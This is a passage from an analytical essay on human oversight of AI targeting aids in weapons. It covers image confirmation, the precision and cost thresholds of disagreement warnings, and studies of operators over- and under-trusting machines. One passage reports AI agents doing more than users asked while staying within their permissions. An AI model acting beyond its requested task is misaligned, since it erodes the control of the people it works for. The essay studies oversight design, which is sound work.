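The possible answers should include "I can't tell". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Their accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points. This is another reason to ask the question before showing the label.

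A second person can catch a false belief if they don't share it. Suppose each of two observers would mistake one farm truck in ten for a gun truck, and the engagement goes ahead only if both call it a target. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one farm truck in a hundred. But if each recognises only nine gun trucks in ten, requiring both to agree raises the number of missed targets from 10 in a hundred to 19. And if both have heard the same radio report about a mounted gun, or are looking through the same haze, they will often make the same errors, and the second observer will catch fewer of them.

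The second person should therefore judge the image before hearing the first person's answer. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* describes a hospital where a nurse verified and countersigned each order after the physician had entered it. That kind of check can catch a typing error, but the nurse starts from the physician's decision. Over time, each person may also come to rely on the other to look carefully. Getting a second judgment takes at least the time to reach another trained person and hear back, which may be trivial in a control room but impossible at an observation post under fire.

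Relying on the operator to ask for a second opinion is probably not enough. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a colleague's view when they disagreed with the AI.

### How confirmation turns into habit

In the emergency departments Green and colleagues studied, a clinician who always confirmed the patient's identity without checking would have been right 998 times in 1,000. When errors are that rare, people can easily learn to click without looking, so it's somewhat surprising that the prompt still worked after two years. The forced delay may have helped.

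Recent experience with AI agents is less reassuring. These programs carry out tasks on a computer and ask for permission along the way. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. A prompt that read "Engage track 14?" would be similarly uninformative.

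These are reports and interviews, so they can't show how quickly attention declines. A programmer approving a file change also has less reason to be careful than someone approving the use of a weapon, but people who care about the outcome can still approve out of habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, having them practise without AI and flagging approvals that look careless. Flagging very fast approvals would be easy to add to image confirmation, but operators could learn to avoid the flag by waiting three seconds before they click.

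### The objection that approval becomes a formality

Critics can object that none of these steps will matter when an operator has only seconds to decide. Mackiewicz (*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, 2026) describes commanders having to act faster than experience or traditional decision-making allows, but also wants human verification to be mandatory for lethal actions. That speed is hard to reconcile with mandatory verification if the verification happens only at the end. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, reports that time pressure also makes people rely more on the machine.

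The objection is right about some engagements. If the operator only has time to press a button, calling that step "image confirmation" falsely assures commanders and the public that someone has checked the image.

But some checks can happen earlier. CNA argues that human control over the final decision to fire doesn't prevent every mistake. It gives the example of a helicopter crew in Afghanistan who fired on a convoy carrying women and children, thinking they were preventing an expected attack. From 2009, the international force there did more of the checking during planning, including studying normal civilian activity in an area. CNA's analysis suggests that this and other changes made at the time reduced civilian casualties, apparently without making the missions less effective, but it can't show how much the earlier checks contributed.

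In Kunar, such a study might have recorded that girls cut grass on the ridge. On the village road, someone could have found out in the afternoon which farmers carry pipes home at dusk. The final image can't easily show these facts, and an operator with ten seconds has no time to discover them.

Programmers have made a similar change with AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that ask the user to approve a plan once instead of every step. But an early approval can cover too much. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents sometimes did more than the participants had asked while staying within their permissions. Similarly, permission given in the afternoon to engage "armed trucks on this road" would leave the hardest judgement, whether a particular truck is armed, until dusk.

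An early check also goes out of date. A building that was empty at noon may have a family in it by evening. The operator still needs a final look to check what could have changed since then, such as who has arrived or whether this is still the same truck. An operator is more likely to be able to answer those questions in a few seconds than to work out from scratch who the people in the picture are.

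## When the system should warn

Suppose the operator has looked at the truck on the village road, judged it to be a gun truck and ordered the engagement. The system can check that order against its own classification of the truck, the reported positions of friendly units, and a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. It can also search for records that contradict each other about what is at that location. Any of these checks can produce a disagreement warning, and they fail in different ways.

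### What the system compares

A position report is strong evidence if it places a friendly unit where the operator is about to fire. The lack of a report is much weaker evidence that no friendly unit is there, because radios break and units move between reports. Position reports also don't cover civilians. A list of protected sites can help civilians, but only at sites that someone has entered and kept up to date.

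Contradictory records can reveal that a list is out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that in 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that a site in Minab, which the US had classified as a naval facility, had become a school. The analyst recorded the change in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

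A program that compared the two records could have found the conflict and passed it to a person years before anyone planned a strike, without having to work out which record was right. Some targeting experts hope for a similar check that uses public sources such as Google Maps. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

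### Second opinions from the same evidence

The system's own classification is the check most likely to repeat the operator's mistake, because the system and the operator often start from the same image. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a program each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 per cent. If both do and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83.1 per cent. But if the program only repeats what the doctor has already seen in the same X-ray, the chance stays at 6.5 per cent.

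Most real cases lie between those extremes. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of the program's evidence that the person already has. They then model a person who ignores the overlap and treats the program's opinion as independent, a mistake people made in earlier experiments. When the overlap is moderate and the program is weak, this person decides worse with the program than without it, because they count the shared evidence twice. Improving the program doesn't reduce the overlap as long as it draws on the same pool of evidence, but adding a new sensor or set of records can.

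Adding another classifier may not help much, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer. Two related models did so 97 per cent of the time on one set of questions. Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. Classifiers of thermal images may behave differently, but a buyer shouldn't assume that two good ones make unrelated mistakes.

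Recognition software can fail badly on things unlike its training data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program had learned from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When the testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Weather can have a similar effect. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* relayed figures in 2024 showing that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, managed about 60 per cent, and 30 per cent in snow. Current software is much better on average, but its accuracy could still drop sharply in unfamiliar conditions.

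Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, list missing and rare examples in the training data among the root causes of faulty recommendations, and warn that such causes may be hard to detect in advance. This is a particular problem for disagreement warnings because a farm truck with an odd load is more likely than an ordinary one to fool the operator and less likely to be in the training data. A test on typical vehicles will therefore tend to overstate how many of the operator's mistakes the software would catch.

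### How many warnings would be right

Warning precision depends on three quantities: the base rate b of misidentifications among intended engagements, the share d of them that the system detects, and the share f of correct decisions that it wrongly warns about. Correct warnings make up bd of all intended engagements and false warnings make up (1 − b)f, so

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Suppose operators decide to engage 1,000 targets and have misidentified 20 of them. A system that detects 90 per cent of these errors gives 18 correct warnings. If it also wrongly warns on 10 per cent of the other 980, it gives 98 false warnings. Only 18 of the 116 warnings, or about 16 per cent, are correct, even though the system classifies 90 per cent of the 1,000 cases correctly.

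The table shows what happens when the numbers change. All of them are invented, since nobody has published a reliable base rate for engagements.

| Misidentifications per 1,000 | Share detected | False-warning rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 40% | 10% | 8 | 98 | 8% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 2 | 100 | 2% |
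| 100 | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Cutting false warnings from 10 to 1 per cent raises precision far more than any improvement in detection could, because correct decisions far outnumber mistakes. The row with 40 per cent detection shows the effect of shared errors. If the haze or the odd load that misled the operator also misleads the software, the software misses 12 of the 20 mistakes but still gives all 98 false warnings. The absence of a warning is then also weak evidence that the target is correct. Of the 894 engagements that go ahead without a warning, 12 (1.3 per cent) are misidentifications, compared with 2 per cent without the system's check.

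If image confirmation lets operators catch half of their mistakes before giving an order, 10 misidentifications remain among 990 intended engagements, and the same warning system has a precision of about 8 per cent instead of 16. The software may also detect a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, because they are likely to be the ones where the picture is most misleading. A fall in precision after image confirmation is introduced could therefore be a sign that image confirmation is helping operators catch mistakes.

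Requiring two kinds of evidence can reduce false warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are mistaken, and two checks each detect 90 per cent of mistakes and wrongly warn on 10 per cent of correct decisions, with unrelated errors. If the system warns only when both checks indicate a mistake, it gives about 16 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so 62 per cent of its warnings are correct. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* proposes a similar approach for hospital alarms. Two classifiers analysing the same thermal image wouldn't achieve this gain, because their errors would be related. A friendly unit's position report should still trigger a warning even if the image classifier doesn't indicate a mistake.

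False warnings add up when each check can warn separately. Four independent checks that each wrongly warn on 3 per cent of correct decisions will together wrongly warn on about 11 per cent. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* found a similar increase when it simulated alarms for patients whose symptoms were about to get worse. For nausea, which worsened in 9.2 per cent of cases, the alarms caught 34.5 per cent of those cases and were right 28.5 per cent of the time. But with nine symptoms and an alarm rate of 10 per cent for each, at least one alarm came before 35.7 per cent of all treatments. When the researchers used a single risk threshold to cap the overall rate at 10 per cent, the alarms for nausea and anxiety disappeared. A designer who caps the total number of warnings on a weapon could likewise remove the warnings about a rare but terrible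 mistake.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A precision of 16 per cent sounds poor, but it may be good enough if the warning costs a few seconds and the mistake would kill a family. To find the threshold, let p be the probability that the operator's decision to engage is wrong, given what the system has found. Let H be the harm of a wrongful engagement, M the cost of missing a lawful target, C the cost of the delay and distraction, and r the chance of a reversal, in which the operator changes the decision after the warning. Without a warning, the expected loss is pH. With one, it is

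(1 − r)pH + r(1 − p)M + C.

The warning is worth giving if this is less than pH, which works out as

p > (M + C/r) / (H + M).

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, use a rule of this form for settings where a person decides first and a program may then contradict them. If the delay does no harm and a wrongful engagement is 99 times as bad as a missed one, the system should warn whenever the probability of a mistake exceeds 1 per cent. This matches the earlier rule that an operator who weighs the two errors this way should be at least 99 per cent sure before firing.

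Suppose a delay is half as bad as letting a target go, and operators reverse their decision half of the time. The threshold rises to 2 per cent, and warnings with a precision of 16 per cent are well worth having on average. For a crew under fire, a delay might be ten times as bad as letting a target go, because someone in the crew could be killed. The threshold is then 21 per cent, and the same warnings do more harm than good on average. If a system uses the same setting at a quiet observation post and in a tank battle, that setting will be wrong for at least one of them.

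The formula treats every reversal of a correct decision as a lost target, but a hold often only delays the shot. It also assumes that operators are as likely to reverse a right decision as a wrong one. If a second look helps them tell the difference, the threshold should be lower. Measured reversal rates also vary too much to give a single value for r.

Taken literally, the formula also gives fewer warnings to operators who are unlikely to listen. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. This avoids wasting time, but it can withhold warnings from people who need them. The soldiers in Kunar, who had been under attack for a week, needed a warning and may have been likely to dismiss it. It would probably be safer to set r at the same reasonable value for everyone and treat frequent dismissals as a reason to improve the warning.

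Someone has to choose values for H, M and C, and the operator may disagree with them. Suppose the operator and the software both put the chance of a gun truck at 90 per cent, but the operator will fire at 85 per cent and the software requires 95. The software will then warn the operator because its threshold is higher, even though it has no new evidence. In Douer and Meyer's model, a rational operator relies less on a machine whose designers weigh errors very differently from the operator, even when the machine is much better at classifying. Commanders should therefore set the values openly and explain them to operators.

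### Yes-or-no and graded warnings

A graded warning shows whether the system estimates the chance of a mistake at 5 per cent or 60, while a yes-or-no warning looks the same in both cases. Suppose that 22 of the 116 warnings in the first example are strong, with 12 correct and 10 false, and the other 94 are weak, with 6 correct and 88 false. The strong warnings then have a precision of about 55 per cent and the weak ones about 6 per cent. Both are worth showing at the observation post, where the threshold is 2 per cent, but the crew under fire, with a threshold of 21 per cent, should see only the strong ones.

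Grades could also help operators decide how much time to spend checking a target. A weak warning might justify another look at the back of the truck, while a strong one might justify calling someone who can see it from another side. The nearest evidence that people would respond to grades comes from work on advice with a stated confidence. People are more likely to accept a program's advice the more its confidence exceeds their own, according to findings that Wolczynski and colleagues build on. This suggests that operators would reverse their decisions more often after a strong warning than after a weak one, but it doesn't show that graded warnings lead to better decisions than yes-or-no warnings.

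Like the confidence scores on labels, graded warnings help only if the grades match how often the system is right. The Air Force program would have given its strongest warnings when it was least reliable. For some disagreements, a specific reason such as "Friendly vehicle reported here 20 seconds ago" is more useful than "70 per cent" because the operator can check it.

### How false alarms wear down compliance

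Designers usually set alarm thresholds low to miss as few dangerous events as possible. This tends to make most alarms false, so people trust them less and respond more slowly or not at all. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this pattern, which researchers call the "cry wolf" phenomenon.

Hospitals have a lot of experience with false alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and 4 reported a mixture. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and sometimes switched them off. *Correlating data from different sensors* reports that 80 to 99 per cent of alarms in clinical medicine are false. It adds that many intensive care units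 have silenced their bedside monitors without an obvious loss of performance, which suggests that those alarms contributed little. In the first example above, 84 per cent of the disagreement warnings are false, which is within the hospital range.

Results from driving simulators are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites several studies in which false alarms made drivers comply less, and others in which compliance stayed about the same when the false-alarm rate changed. In its own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored the warnings even when they were fairly reliable. One earlier study found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had stopped relying on the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. An operator who discounts a poor warning system may similarly be less inclined to treat the absence of a warning as permission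 to fire.

How often a system warns may matter separately from how accurate its warnings are. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 online participants estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Participants who saw a program's estimate every time, after making their own, adopted it in 30.5 per cent of the cases where the two differed, compared with 73.5 per cent for those who saw it only when another program predicted that it would help.

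Better timing can't explain most of that gap, since people who saw the estimate at random times still adopted it 68 per cent of the time. Within this random group, those who happened to get less advice were more likely to follow it, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, but their experiment doesn't isolate what caused the difference between the groups. The participants also weren't under the pressure of an engagement.

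Operators of weapons may also misjudge which warnings were false. A driver who gets a collision warning soon finds out whether there was a car in the way, but an operator who overrides a warning and destroys a truck may never learn that it was carrying only pipes, and so remember the warning as a false alarm. Compliance could therefore fall even if most warnings were correct. Reviewing a sample of overridden warnings and telling operators the results would at least give them a more accurate idea of how often the system is right.

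### Programs that learn when to advise

Researchers have begun to train programs to decide when advice is worth giving, instead of setting a threshold by hand. Noti and Chen trained a program on 6,250 earlier human estimates to predict when the advice would be more accurate than the person. It chose correctly 74 per cent of the time. People who got this selective advice made more accurate estimates than people who always got advice, scoring 0.622 against 0.578 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

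The improvement was uneven. Participants rated 23 per cent of harmless defendants as high-risk, down from 38 per cent, but they also rated 51 per cent of actual violators as low-risk, up from 42 per cent. A designer of disagreement warnings would have to look at both kinds of error as well as the overall score.

Selective advice also preserved a strength of people's own estimates. People were unusually accurate when they gave a risk of zero, which the program never did. Those who always saw the program's estimates began to imitate them in their own first estimates and almost stopped giving zero. Operators who confirm targets from images might similarly start to judge trucks as the software does if they see its assessment after every decision, and their mistakes would then overlap more with its own.

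Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, prove that the best rule is to show advice when it is expected to reduce the person's errors by more than a certain amount, rather than whenever a case is difficult. In their data on fraudulent emails, advice made people less accurate on average. Choosing when to show it by expected benefit beat showing none, but showing it for the cases that were hardest for their program never did. A hazy picture of a truck is a hard case, but a warning about it has little value if the software can't interpret the picture any better than the operator can.

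The two experiments, with 545 people in all, had mixed results. People classified noisy images more accurately when the program decided when to show advice than when they could request it themselves (80 against 77 per cent). With emails, accuracy did not differ significantly (82 against 83 per cent), and people followed unrequested advice 85 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for advice they had asked for. Disagreement warnings are always unrequested, so people may resist them too.

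Other results are encouraging, but they come from settings less like a decision to engage. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) found that a limited number of well-chosen interventions helped chess players of low and middling skill, in a test with 20 players and 600 games. In a simulation in *When not to help* (2025), 91 per cent of decisions were correct with well-timed advice, compared with 85 per cent with constant advice and 77 per cent with none. Wolczynski and colleagues, who also used simulated people, found that constant advice could do more harm than good even when the program was more accurate than the person, because resolving each disagreement took time.

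It would be hard to train such a program for real engagements. Giacchetta and colleagues' method needs similar cases, some that people decided with advice and some without. Withholding warnings from real engagements to collect these would be indefensible, so the cases would have to come from exercises, and the program might then do badly in the field for the same reasons as the classifier. Confirmed misidentifications are also rare, and many misidentifications are never discovered.

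*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, counts nine works that learn when or how to intervene and six that use rules or thresholds. It describes rules as easy to inspect but brittle when conditions change, and finds that almost no work on learned policies addresses what such a policy may do, to whom, and with how much uncertainty. For warnings about a reported friendly position or a protected site, a fixed rule is the better choice for now because commanders can read and test it before anyone relies on it. A learned policy has more to offer when the disagreement is about the image, but until it has data from conditions like those in the field, nobody can know which warnings it would wrongly withhold.

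## How operators respond when the machine disagrees

A disagreement warning prevents a misidentification only if the operator heeds it. Operators over-accept disagreement when they reverse a correct decision because of a false warning, and under-accept it when they go ahead with a wrong decision despite a correct warning. In the village road example, over-acceptance would let a real gun truck drive on, and under-acceptance would kill a farmer carrying pipes.

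*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can only tell whether someone relied on a machine when the two disagree, since a person who agrees with it may have reached the same view independently. The most useful experiments on reliance therefore have people commit to an answer before the machine contradicts them. Very few of these experiments have used a simulated weapon.

### Random advice in a drone simulation

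*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing how operators respond when a machine disagrees with them about a target. In its first experiment, 135 university students controlled a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 trials, the student saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a wavy line for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot, either standing in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed. The student answered and rated their confidence again, heard another comment from the robot, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

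The robot presented itself as an independent observer that could make mistakes. It couldn't actually process the images, and it disagreed on half of the trials whether or not the student was right. The students got no feedback during the simulation on whether an answer was correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so they couldn't protect civilians by never firing.

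The students kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time when the robot agreed, but reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications when it disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right after the robot disagreed, barely better than chance. When the robot disagreed, their decisions about the missile went against their first identification 61.9 per cent of the time. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on the screen.

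The students began unsure, with an average confidence of 55. Those who kept their answer after a disagreement had started at 66, and those who reversed had started at 49. Confidence was still only 48 after a reversal, so many students seem to have followed the robot without being convinced. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, although its opinion was random and contained no information. An operator who gets no warning might become surer of a wrong decision in the same way.

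Students who had first identified an enemy reversed more often than those who had first identified an ally, so people were easier to talk out of firing than into it, which is preferable. The pooled reversal rate of 58.3 per cent therefore probably understates how often they would have heeded a warning against an engagement.

The second experiment put 423 American adults through the same task online with one of three virtual robots: the humanoid, a box-like machine with the same voice and reactions, or the same machine showing its answer in a text box. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 67.9, 68.9 and 65.1 per cent of their identifications respectively. Across the three groups, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The text box most resembles a message on a weapon's display, and it was nearly as persuasive as the humanoid, so making a warning plain and impersonal probably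 won't do much to prevent over-acceptance. Participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and those who thought the robot was better at it reversed their identifications more often.

UC Merced's press statement, *Study* (2024), reports that about two thirds of people let the robot change their minds. The article counts decisions rather than people, so some participants may have given way almost every time and others hardly ever. That difference would matter to anyone choosing operators.

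Holbrook and colleagues state that they did not intend the task to model how the military identifies targets. The biggest difference is probably that the symbol was gone when the photograph came back, so participants had only a fading memory to consult, whereas an operator warned about a truck can look at it again. The participants also had no relevant training. And because no human colleague ever gave the advice, the experiments can't show whether people yield more to a machine than to another person. For these reasons, the reversal rates are a poor forecast of what trained operators would do. But they do show that people who are unsure, and who believe that lives depend on their answer, will often abandon a correct answer because of baseless advice.

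### How often a warning has to be right

The published averages make it possible to estimate whether the students were at least more willing to reverse wrong answers than right ones. Let x be the share of right answers they reversed when the robot disagreed, and y the share of wrong answers. There were only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong one always made it right. If 72.1 per cent of first answers were right on the disagreement trials, as they were overall, then

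0.721x + 0.279y = 0.583 (all reversals)

0.721(1 − x) + 0.279y = 0.538 (final accuracy).

This gives x = 0.53 and y = 0.72, so the students reversed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They had only a limited ability to tell a correct objection from a mistaken one.

The formula for when to warn used a single reversal rate for right and wrong decisions. With two rates, and with both kinds of error counting equally, warnings prevent more mistakes than they cause if

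precision > x / (x + y) = 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.72), or about 43 per cent.

The robot's objections were right only when the student was wrong, about 28 per cent of the time. That is well below 43 per cent, so accuracy fell.

In the earlier example, only 18 of 116 warnings were correct, a precision of 16 per cent. Operators who behaved like the students would abandon 13 of the 18 wrongful engagements and 52 of the 98 justified ones. The warnings would be worth having only if a wrongful engagement counts at least four times as heavily as abandoning a justified one. Someone weighing a farmer's life against the escape of one truck would probably accept that weighting at once, but a tank crew that expects the other vehicle to shoot back might not.

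The next table applies other reversal rates to the same 116 warnings. Only the first row comes from the experiment.

| Right decisions reversed | Wrong decisions reversed | Wrongful engagements prevented | Justified engagements abandoned | Abandoned for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 72% | 13 | 52 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 18 | 98 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 2 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 72% | 13 | 10 | 0.8 |

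An operator who obeys every warning and one who dismisses nine in ten regardless of merit give up the same amount for each mistake they avoid. Persuading operators to accept more or fewer warnings therefore doesn't improve this ratio. It improves only if they get better at telling correct warnings from false ones, as in the last row of the table.

Like the earlier formula, the calculation treats every abandoned engagement as a lost target. It also ignores any harm from delay. It pools disagreements in both directions, although the students yielded more readily in one of them. It assumes reversal rates would stay the same at any precision, although false warnings can reduce compliance over time. The assumption about first answers matters less, because the threshold stays between 42 and 44 per cent if 65 to 75 per cent of those answers were right on the disagreement trials.

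The second experiment is harder to reconcile with this method. The same equations imply that participants reversed 70 per cent of their right answers and 62 per cent of their wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues found with their statistical model that right answers were less likely to change. These results are consistent only if more than 75 per cent of first answers were right on the disagreement trials, ten points above the average for the experiment. Some part of the simple calculation evidently fails there, so 43 per cent is best treated as a rough figure from a single experiment.

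Reversing a decision this readily can be sensible. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time and its errors had been unrelated to the students', it would have disagreed on about a third of the trials and been right in 78 per cent of those disagreements. With the same reversal rates, the students' accuracy would have risen from 72 to 86 per cent. In the weapon example, an equally accurate system gives mostly false warnings, because the operators are wrong 2 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the students. Giving way so readily does harm there, and operators can't tell whether it will help or harm unless they have some idea of how often they themselves are wrong.

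### When people ignore the machine

The veterinary radiologists described earlier also made their judgements before seeing the AI's output, and they changed only 5 per cent of the judgements it contradicted. They were experts and still had the X-ray in front of them. Outside the drone experiments, there is plenty of evidence of people giving a machine too little weight.

In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (2023), Camacho, Bolton and colleagues had 14 people at the University of Virginia decide whether to fire on armed robots and drones in a simple simulation. A person, a small robot or a computer voice gave them commands, and the researchers warned them that the commands might be wrong. The four soldiers and five officer cadets waited for each command to finish before firing. Four of the other five students ignored the commands and engaged as they saw fit, while the fifth listened when unsure.

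The students lost very little by ignoring the voice, because the targets were easy. Average accuracy was at least 98 per cent for recognising the enemy and at least 93 per cent for deciding whether to fire. This is compatible with the drone experiments, where the task was hard and people deferred to the machine. The soldiers in Gardony and colleagues' study likewise relied on the software for distant figures and on their own eyes for near ones. People seem to use the machine when they can't judge a target themselves. That is sensible as long as they know when they can't, but the soldiers in Kunar did not doubt their own judgement.

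Some soldiers in the gunnery study said they had recognised a target they shouldn't shoot and fired anyway. A warning that repeated what they already knew might not have stopped them. Participants never looked at the robot once the task began, because they were watching the targets. They could miss a warning in a corner of the display for the same reason, so it probably belongs on or beside the image of the target. But Camacho and colleagues gave their commands before participants decided, so they did not test how people respond when a machine contradicts them. Fourteen participants are also too few to support firm conclusions about soldiers and students.

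Several recent studies also lean towards under-acceptance, though none of them involves weapons. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. This was because most of the advice was correct. If the groups in the experiment were equally large, the published figures imply that the AI was right about 75 per cent of the time, and that people overrode 28 per cent of its correct advice and 39 per cent of its wrong advice. Like the drone students, they did a little better than overriding at random.

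People who accept a machine's advice too rarely may distrust the machine or overrate their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tried to separate the two causes in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and overconfidence in their own judgement explained more of this than distrust of the AI did. If operators are similar, telling them how good the system is will address only the smaller cause. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident.

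People find it harder to correct a mistake after a machine has confirmed it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. Overall, they missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to adopt a correct answer from the AI, and abandoned a correct answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent of cases. But when one AI had confirmed a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5 per cent of their opportunities to adopt a correct one. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up correct ones more than 10 per cent of the time. How well a team answered questions didn't predict how well it used the AI, and some of the strongest teams relied on it too little.

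A weapon may first label a truck "hostile" and then issue a warning because a different check, such as a position report, conflicts with the label. The operator then has one machine output that supports the decision to engage and one that opposes it, and may well trust the one that matches their own view. The interface could reduce this problem by withdrawing or greying out the label when the warning appears, though nobody seems to have tested this in a simulated engagement.

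High stakes might also make operators more resistant to the machine's advice than students in a simulation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes earlier research in which people grew more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes of a decision rose. The drone experiments tried to create a sense of grave stakes, and participants still readily trusted the machine, but they all knew that nobody would die.

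### Silence from the machine

Operators respond to the absence of a warning as well as to warnings. Researchers who study alarms call acting on an alert "compliance" and taking no precautions when there is no alert "reliance". *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reviews experiments on how system errors affect both. In some, false alarms mainly reduced compliance and missed targets mainly reduced reliance. In others, false alarms reduced both, apparently because people lost trust in the system as a whole.

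In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, participants acted as gunners in a simulated vehicle while also running a ground robot, and an aid signalled the direction of hostile targets. With the aid, they found more hostile targets but noticed significantly fewer neutral ones, which it did not signal, presumably because they looked where the aid directed them and spent less time on the rest of the scene. An operator who trusts a system to object when something is wrong might similarly stop looking for bystanders, such as a child beside a truck.

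When Chen and Terrence made the aid prone to false alarms, participants who thought they were good at controlling their attention did worse. Those who thought they were poor at it did worse when the aid missed targets instead, perhaps because they relied on it more. The best sensitivity setting may therefore differ between gunners.

Chen and Terrence also cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automation less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than no automation. A buyer could easily misapply that figure to disagreement warnings. The system in the earlier example is well above the threshold, classifying 90 per cent of cases correctly, yet 84 per cent of its warnings are false.

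### Telling operators how reliable the system is

The obvious way to make people more selective is to tell them how reliable the system is. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Justin Hollands of Canada's defence research agency have studied this approach for soldiers' identification aids. In one of their set-ups, described by the technology news site Motherboard, a soldier surrounded by screens looks through the sight of a modified rifle, and yellow boxes mark some of the objects in the scene. The researchers tell the soldier beforehand how reliable the boxes are, usually between 50 and 100 per cent, and which kinds of people the aid detects more readily.

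Soldiers who knew about this bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whatever the bias. Jamieson concludes that such an aid needn't be perfect if its users understand its limits, and that money might be better spent on explaining its reliability than on perfecting it. That seems right for detecting targets, but it's less clear for identifying them, since a soldier can find many more targets and still be just as likely to mistake a farmer for one.

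In a 2009 combat identification experiment, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that information about how likely the aid was to be right helped people adjust their reliance on it. Other researchers have found that such information made no difference. A study of image experts suggests one reason the benefit might be limited. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) had 12 professional analysts search radar images with an aid that marked possible targets. When the aid was more reliable, the analysts found more real targets but also reported more false ones, and when it was less reliable they reported fewer of both. The aid's reliability changed how readily they called something a target, but not how well they could tell targets from other things.

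Moving the threshold is still worthwhile if it started in the wrong place. Operators who reverse half of their correct decisions because they think the system is nearly infallible would do better to know that it isn't. But they need the right number. Telling them that the system is "90 per cent accurate" would encourage them to yield to warnings that are correct one time in six. Telling them that about one in six of these warnings has been right is more honest, although an operator might take it as permission to ignore them all. It would help to add that each warning is still worth checking because the target could be a family.

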